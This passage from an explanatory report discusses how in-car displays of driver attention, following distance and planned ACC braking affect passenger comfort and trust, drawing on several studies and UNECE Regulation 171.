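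A display of the driver's attention worked better than either distance display, reducing discomfort in situations that people had rated at least moderately uncomfortable. Passengers may have cared less about the distance itself than about whether the driver was ready to react. Some also complained that the distance display stayed green when the car ahead was too close for their liking. A green display does not reassure passengers who disagree with its threshold, and may make them trust it less.

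People still liked having the information. Eighteen of the 19 felt most comfortable on a ride with one of the three aids, and one preferred the ride without any. Here again, people's overall opinion of a system looks better than their moment-to-moment ratings.

For ACC, showing drivers what the car is about to do may help more than telling them the gap is safe. Ittner and colleagues describe a field study in which drivers saw a red and green bar behind the vehicle ahead, and ACC began to brake when their car entered the red part. Drivers felt more secure and drove no worse. A driver who can see when the car will brake no longer has to wonder when it will. Ittner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted an automated taxi more when it showed its planned path, traffic controls or other road users.

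Experience can also reassure people without a display, as it did in the Stuttgart study, but uneventful trips don't show how the car would handle an emergency. UNECE warns in the introduction to Regulation 171 that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less.

An accurate distance display should therefore be able to worry people as well as reassure them. It could show the gap in seconds next to an alert driver's response time. A passenger who is nervous at a 2-second gap might then relax, while a driver who had overestimated their usual gap might choose a longer setting.
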